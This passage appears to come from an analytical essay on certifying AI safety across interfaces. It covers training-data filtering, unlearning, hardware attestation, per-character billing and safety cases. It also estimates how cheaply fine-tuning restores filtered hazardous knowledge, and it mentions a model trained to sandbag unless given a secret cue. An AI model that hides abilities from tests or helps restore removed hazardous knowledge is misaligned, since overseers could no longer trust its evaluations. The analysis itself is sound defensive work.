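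The guarantee doesn't extend to translation, because translating an English request into French replaces nearly every token, and erasing tokens can't restore the English text that the filter recognised. A picture or recording of the request may contain no text tokens at all. In these cases the filter has to recognise the request in the new language or medium, and a tester can only find out whether it does by testing it there.

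## Certificates tied to the model instead of the interface

Nobody can list and test every form that a harmful request might take, but a developer could instead certify a property that stays the same when the format changes. A certificate consists of a safety claim, the evidence for it, the interfaces it covers and the conditions under which it lapses. The claim could be that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge, or that a service runs exactly the weights and safeguards that passed a test. Regulators and customers can also choose measures that nobody profits from misreporting.

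### Removing the knowledge

A model that never learned a fact can't reveal it when prompted in another language or without its chat template. The most direct way to get such a model is to filter the data before the main training run. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for weapons-related biology. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models on 550 billion tokens each, some on the full data and some on filtered data.

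The strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, or 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. A milder version used a small classifier to keep flagged documents that were harmless in the final phase. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the training compute.

To measure the missing knowledge, the researchers started from a four-option multiple-choice test on which always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and the filtered models scored no better than chance on it. Filtering didn't measurably reduce their general knowledge.

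Dropping whole documents also removes harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) hid individual tokens instead. They removed medical knowledge and tried to keep the rest of biology. Medical knowledge was a stand-in for dangerous abilities, which their models, with up to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show. The largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

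The filtered model was also easier to train to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, it refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. Rathi and Radford suggest that this is because it only had to tell familiar from unfamiliar material, which is simpler than judging harm.

The format problem still partly affects filtering, because the filter has to recognise the forbidden material in the training data. O'Brien and colleagues mention the many languages of internet text as one difficulty. But the developer faces this problem only once, before training, with a fixed collection of text and no opponent adapting to each decision. The developer can also err on the side of removing too much. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier works if the developer sets it to remove more and spends more on training.

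### How cheaply the knowledge comes back

For an existing model, the alternative to filtering is unlearning, which is further training intended to remove knowledge. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites tests by Łucki and colleagues in which a very small amount of fine-tuning on unrelated text restored most of the hazardous ability. They concluded that unlearning mostly hides knowledge, much as safety tuning does. Unlearning can also make a model do worse on harmless questions that contain vocabulary from the unlearned topic, which resembles the keyword shortcut in refusals.

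Newer methods do somewhat better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares two methods at points where both models have forgotten roughly the same amount. With the paper's addition, the model recovered less of the forgotten material after fine-tuning, though it still recovered some.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on biology text of the kind the filter had removed. They report substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer had undone earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit-breaking, which diverts a model's internal activations.

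*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) treats the same experiment as a measure of how much training it takes to recover the lost performance. It estimates that a run of ten thousand steps costs about $50 in rented computing time. The estimate assumes that the person already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model, which may not be true.

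Maiwald and colleagues experimented on protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of sentences. Researchers usually release these models with downloadable weights, and the most common safeguard is filtering viral data out of the training set. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins largely intact. The effect grew with model size.

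Fine-tuning on the missing data then restored almost all of the loss. The most expensive case, on the largest model, took at most 2.4 × 10^19 operations. On an H100 chip at 34% utilisation, that is

2.4 × 10^19 / (0.34 × 10^15) ≈ 71,000 seconds

or about 20 hours, which costs roughly $80 at $4 an hour. By the 6ND formula, training this model took about 5.7 × 10^21 operations, so undoing the filter cost around 0.4% as much as the original training. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that some of the filtered ability of Evo 2, a model of DNA, was recoverable even without fine-tuning.

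It is unclear whether larger models would be harder to restore. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more training to restore, both in total and as a share of the original training tokens. Rathi and Radford found that this share fell as their language models grew. The results aren't directly comparable, because Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, while Rathi and Radford used more tokens for larger models. Both studies used models far smaller than frontier models.

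A user can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models each question with the summary that contained the answer. The filtered models did well. Adding circuit-breaking made them much worse at using the summary, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

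This weakness matters less when the text is easy to find, because a person who can find it with a search tool could read it without the model. It matters more when the model can combine scattered facts that the person wouldn't understand. On a hosted service, the same property can be useful, because the developer could connect a filtered model to a restricted library only for approved researchers.

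A certificate for a filtered model should therefore report, besides its test score, how well the model does with relevant documents in the prompt and how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the ability. Current evidence suggests that the amount of fine-tuning would be too small to justify publishing the weights of a model whose missing knowledge is dangerous. Filtering is a much stronger protection for a hosted model without a fine-tuning service, because users can't change the weights.

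### Binding a test result to exact weights

A certificate is of little use if the developer can test one model and serve another. Statistical checks for such substitutions are poor at detecting small changes and often need a copy of the weights. Attestation is cryptographic or hardware evidence of which model, code or workload ran. It usually relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so the machine's operator can't read or alter what runs inside.

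Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype for safety tests. It works as follows:

1. The protected environment starts from a published software image, creates an encryption key and proves to both sides that it is genuine. The developer then uploads its weights in encrypted form, and the auditor does the same with its test questions and code. Neither sees the other's material.
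2. The environment computes a separate hash, or fingerprint, for the weights, the test code and the questions.
3. The test runs inside the environment, and the hardware signs a statement that links the three fingerprints to the score. The statement goes into a public log.
4. When a customer uses the service, another protected environment loads the model and compares its fingerprint with the log. If they differ, it stops. If they match, it signs each answer together with the prompt, the model's fingerprint and the score.

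The customer's software has to check a signature before relying on it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists three checks: that the signature traces back to the processor's manufacturer, that the measured software matches an approved version, and that the reply contains a fresh random number, so nobody can replay an old reply. For Nvidia's chips, *EnclaveX* (2026) adds a query to an online service that lists revoked certificates.

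The fingerprint of the weights isn't enough on its own. The same weights can refuse a request under one system prompt and answer it under another, and a developer can switch off a monitor without touching the model. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) therefore includes the system prompt in the signed statement, along with a small set of added weights that make the model more robust. *KNOX* (2026) covers systems of several models, including any that judge the others' work, and attests that a tool ran only after every applicable safeguard had approved it. A certificate for a whole service could combine all of this in one fingerprint:

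F = H(weights, chat template, system prompt, monitors, tools, sampling settings)

H is the hash function. If the developer removes the monitor or changes the template, F changes and the old certificate no longer matches.

### What attestation leaves unproved

A valid signature shows that a particular test produced a particular score on particular weights, but not that the test was any good. If the auditor used only the chat format, the signed result is genuine but covers only that format. A model that a developer has trained to underperform unless given a secret cue would also pass verification, because the tested and served weights are the same.

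The prototype has a related gap, because its attestation proves that one model was derived from another but not that the two behave alike. Schnabl and colleagues could fit only a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B into their environment, and they let a developer serve the full model based on a test of the compressed one. On 500 prompts, the compressed model gave toxic answers 2.4% of the time and the full model 2.6%, a difference of one answer. But they scored 51.4% and 58.9% on a general-knowledge test, so testing the compressed model would have understated what the full one can do. For this reason, a certificate of low ability should cover only the version that the auditor tested.

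Attestation also protects only people who ask for it. A customer who wants the certified model can insist on a signature, but someone who wants an unguarded model will run downloaded weights or use a service that doesn't offer signatures. A regulator would need some way to find an uncertified service to stop a developer from operating it on the side.

Everyone involved has to trust the hardware maker, and researchers have repeatedly found flaws in protected environments. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that each user can rely on a maker they trust. This makes the result harder to forge, but it also increases the risk of theft because a flaw in any one system could expose the weights or the test questions.

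The cost has fallen quickly. The 2025 prototype ran on ordinary processors and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without protection and $0.12 on an unprotected GPU. A protected test therefore cost about 48 times as much as one on an unprotected GPU. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how much protection slows newer chips that have it built in.

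| Workload on protected B200 chips | Speed lost |
|---|---|
| Answering, one chip, well-configured software | Under 1% |
| Answering, four chips | About 1.5% |
| Answering, eight chips | About 3% |
| Answering, standard software or unfavourable settings | 30–40% |
| Training, eight chips | 10–13% |

The chips calculate as fast as before, and the extra time goes into encrypting what passes between them and the rest of the machine. In one synthetic test, a step of text generation took 2.4 times as long with protection when the processor sent about 181 separate instructions, but only 4% longer when it bundled them into one. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, didn't measure the overhead of attestation or test whether the protection holds against an attacker, so their figures cover only the overhead of the protected environment, not that of a complete certificate.

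### Making a false report unprofitable

Even when nobody can verify a report, a regulator or customer may be able to remove the incentive to falsify it. The clearest worked example concerns billing rather than safety. Most AI services charge by the token, and the provider counts the tokens. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same text can be split into tokens in different ways. A model might produce "Damascus" as two tokens and the provider could report four, which would double the customer's charge for the same word.

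They write the provider's gain from an answer as

U = r(reported tokens) − c(actual tokens) − cost of preparing the report

where r is the price and c is the cost of running the model. Overstating the count raises r and leaves c unchanged. Competition can make this worse. A provider that advertises a price 20% below its rival's and reports 25% more tokens earns the same per answer, and it attracts more customers.

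Requiring the provider to reveal how probable each token was would only partly prevent overcharging. A customer could then reject an implausible split, and the researchers prove that finding the longest plausible one is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case. But a dishonest provider doesn't need the longest split. In a setting that makes the output unusually varied, a provider using a simple shortcut could overcharge for a small Llama model's answers by up to 11.2%, 1.8% or 0.28%, depending on how strictly the service excluded improbable tokens.

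Their remedy is to charge by the character, and the proof is short. Suppose two ways of splitting the same text have different prices. A provider whose model produced the cheaper split would then gain by reporting the dearer one. To remove the incentive, every split of a text must therefore have the same price, including the split into single characters. If the price of an answer is the sum of the prices of its tokens, it follows that

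r(text) = Σ (occurrences of each character × price of that character)

If a provider charges the same price for every character, the bill is that price times the length of the text, so the provider earns the same however it splits it. For example, it always bills "Damascus" as eight characters.

The proof assumes that a text's price is the sum of its tokens' prices, that every individual character is also a token, and that the provider reports the text truthfully. The method doesn't stop a provider from making its model wordier. Customers also have to see the text to count it, so the method offers little help with reasoning that some services charge for but don't show.

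A provider can charge per character and keep its average profit by multiplying its token price by the average number of tokens per character. At $10 per million tokens and 0.25 tokens per character (invented figures), it would charge $2.50 per million characters. For the small Llama model, 92% to 94% of answers remained profitable under this pricing method. The answers that lost money had fewer characters per token than average, as answers to non-English prompts often do, so providers might become less willing to serve users who write such prompts.

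Compute accounting has the same weakness as token billing, except that a developer close to a threshold wants a low total instead of a high one. A rule that counts training, data generation and abandoned runs equally removes one reason to misclassify work, just as charging by the character removes the gain from splitting text into more tokens. But a customer can count characters, while a regulator can't see operations, so the developer can still lie about the total.

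### The precedent of vehicle emissions

A manufacturer that knows exactly what an official test looks like can design its product to cheat. Volkswagen, for example, fitted diesel cars with software that recognised when a car was being tested and cut its harmful exhaust during the test. According to Transport & Environment's *VW caught cheating emissions tests by US regulators after ICCT tip-off*, the company faced a recall of 11 million cars worldwide.

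Fortune (2015) reports that the International Council on Clean Transportation, the non-profit group behind the discovery, set out to prove that modern diesels were clean. It commissioned researchers at West Virginia University, who put portable measuring equipment in two Volkswagens and a BMW and drove them on public roads. The equipment measured emissions continuously over many types of road, according to Scientific American's *The Science behind the Volkswagen Emissions Scandal*. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and the other at least five times, according to Autocar Pro.

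The study was cheap, with an award of about $69,000 according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), who were on the university team. Getting an explanation for the measurements took much longer than making them. The team's timeline (CAFEE, 2019) dates the road tests to spring 2013 and the final report to May 2014. Volkswagen's engineers admitted to the software on 3 September 2015, almost 16 months after the report.

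Since September 2017, the European Union has also required a road test to approve new car models. Traffic, hills and weather make road results less repeatable than laboratory ones, so the rules at first allowed nitrogen oxide emissions of up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit. A regulator that tests in realistic conditions has to allow some margin for this variation.

For AI, the equivalent of a road test is to buy ordinary access under an ordinary name, ask the model the same questions and compare the results with the official ones. The provider then can't treat the tester differently without also treating some customers differently. The tester still needs unpublished questions. As with the road measurements, a discrepancy wouldn't show its cause. The provider might have changed the weights, the template or a monitor, or the two samples might differ by chance. An attested fingerprint would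 rule out several of these explanations, so the two methods are more useful together.

### Safety cases and when a certificate lapses

Car makers and healthcare providers already use safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment", a definition quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). It includes the reasons why passing certain tests makes a product safe, which a list of passed tests leaves out. Companies maintain the safety case from the start of development until they retire the system.

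The words "given operating environment" make the interface part of the claim. A developer might claim that its model gives no serious help with biological weapons through its API. Its evidence might be that the training data was filtered, the bare model scored poorly with strong tools, a monitor covers all traffic, and attestation shows that the service uses this model and this monitor. Each piece of evidence holds only under certain conditions, and writing them down in advance lets everyone see when the certificate lapses. The rules in the following table are one way to do this.

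| Event | Evidence that lapses | What renewal requires |
|---|---|---|
| The developer fine-tunes the model | All tests of the old weights | New tests of ability and refusals |
| The system prompt or template changes | Refusal tests | The same requests in the new set-up |
| A monitor changes or goes offline | Tests with safeguards on | New tests, or restoring the old monitor |
| The model gains search or other tools | The claim that it lacks the knowledge | Ability tests with those tools |
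| The developer publishes the weights | Everything that relies on monitors or attestation | Ability tests of the bare model after fine-tuning |
| The hardware maker revokes a key | Attestations signed with that key | A new run on repaired hardware |
| Somebody finds a cheaper attack | The stated cost of defeating the safeguards | A new adversarial test |

A certificate tied to an exact fingerprint of the model's weights lapses automatically after any change to them, even one that corrects a safety fault. The repaired model would lose its certificate while the faulty version kept it. A sensible rule would let a developer install an urgent fix at once and complete a shorter test within a fixed period. The regulator should define what counts as a fix, since developers could otherwise define it in a way that lets them avoid retesting.

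Some certificates should also expire after a set time, even if the model has not changed, so that the developer has to check whether their claims are still true. Suppose that restoring a removed ability costs $1 million today and becomes three times cheaper each year. After three years it costs about $37,000, and a claim that only a wealthy organisation could do it is no longer true.

Keeping certificates current is hard. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) discusses dynamic safety cases, which take in new evidence continuously and track its versions. It warns that live data can overwhelm the people or software handling it, that updating a safety argument automatically is complex, and that common standards don't exist yet. A developer could start more simply by having its service check a public list of lapsed certificates, as software already does for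 revoked hardware keys. If somebody has already downloaded the weights, a lapsed certificate can warn users but can't remove the copy.

### The designs compared

| Design | Changes it resists | Trust it requires | Readiness | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | New templates, languages and media; loss of a monitor | Testers have tried hard to restore the knowledge | Most leading developers use basic versions | Cheap fine-tuning; knowledge supplied in the prompt |
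| Unlearning | Some changes of prompt | The same | Research | Very little fine-tuning restores the knowledge |
| Attested tests and service | Unannounced changes to weights, prompts or monitors | The hardware maker and the designer of the test | Prototypes, on chips that already exist | A poor test gets a genuine signature; downloaded weights escape |
| Charging by character | Different ways of splitting the same text | Almost none for visible text | A proposal that needs no new technology | Wordier answers; hidden reasoning |
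| Tests through ordinary access | Special treatment of official testers | Independent testers with fresh questions | Established for cars; possible now for hosted models | Shows a difference without its cause |
| Safety case with lapse rules | Any change that the rules name | The judgement of whoever reviews the argument | Established in other industries; early for AI | Hard to keep current; can't recall downloaded copies |
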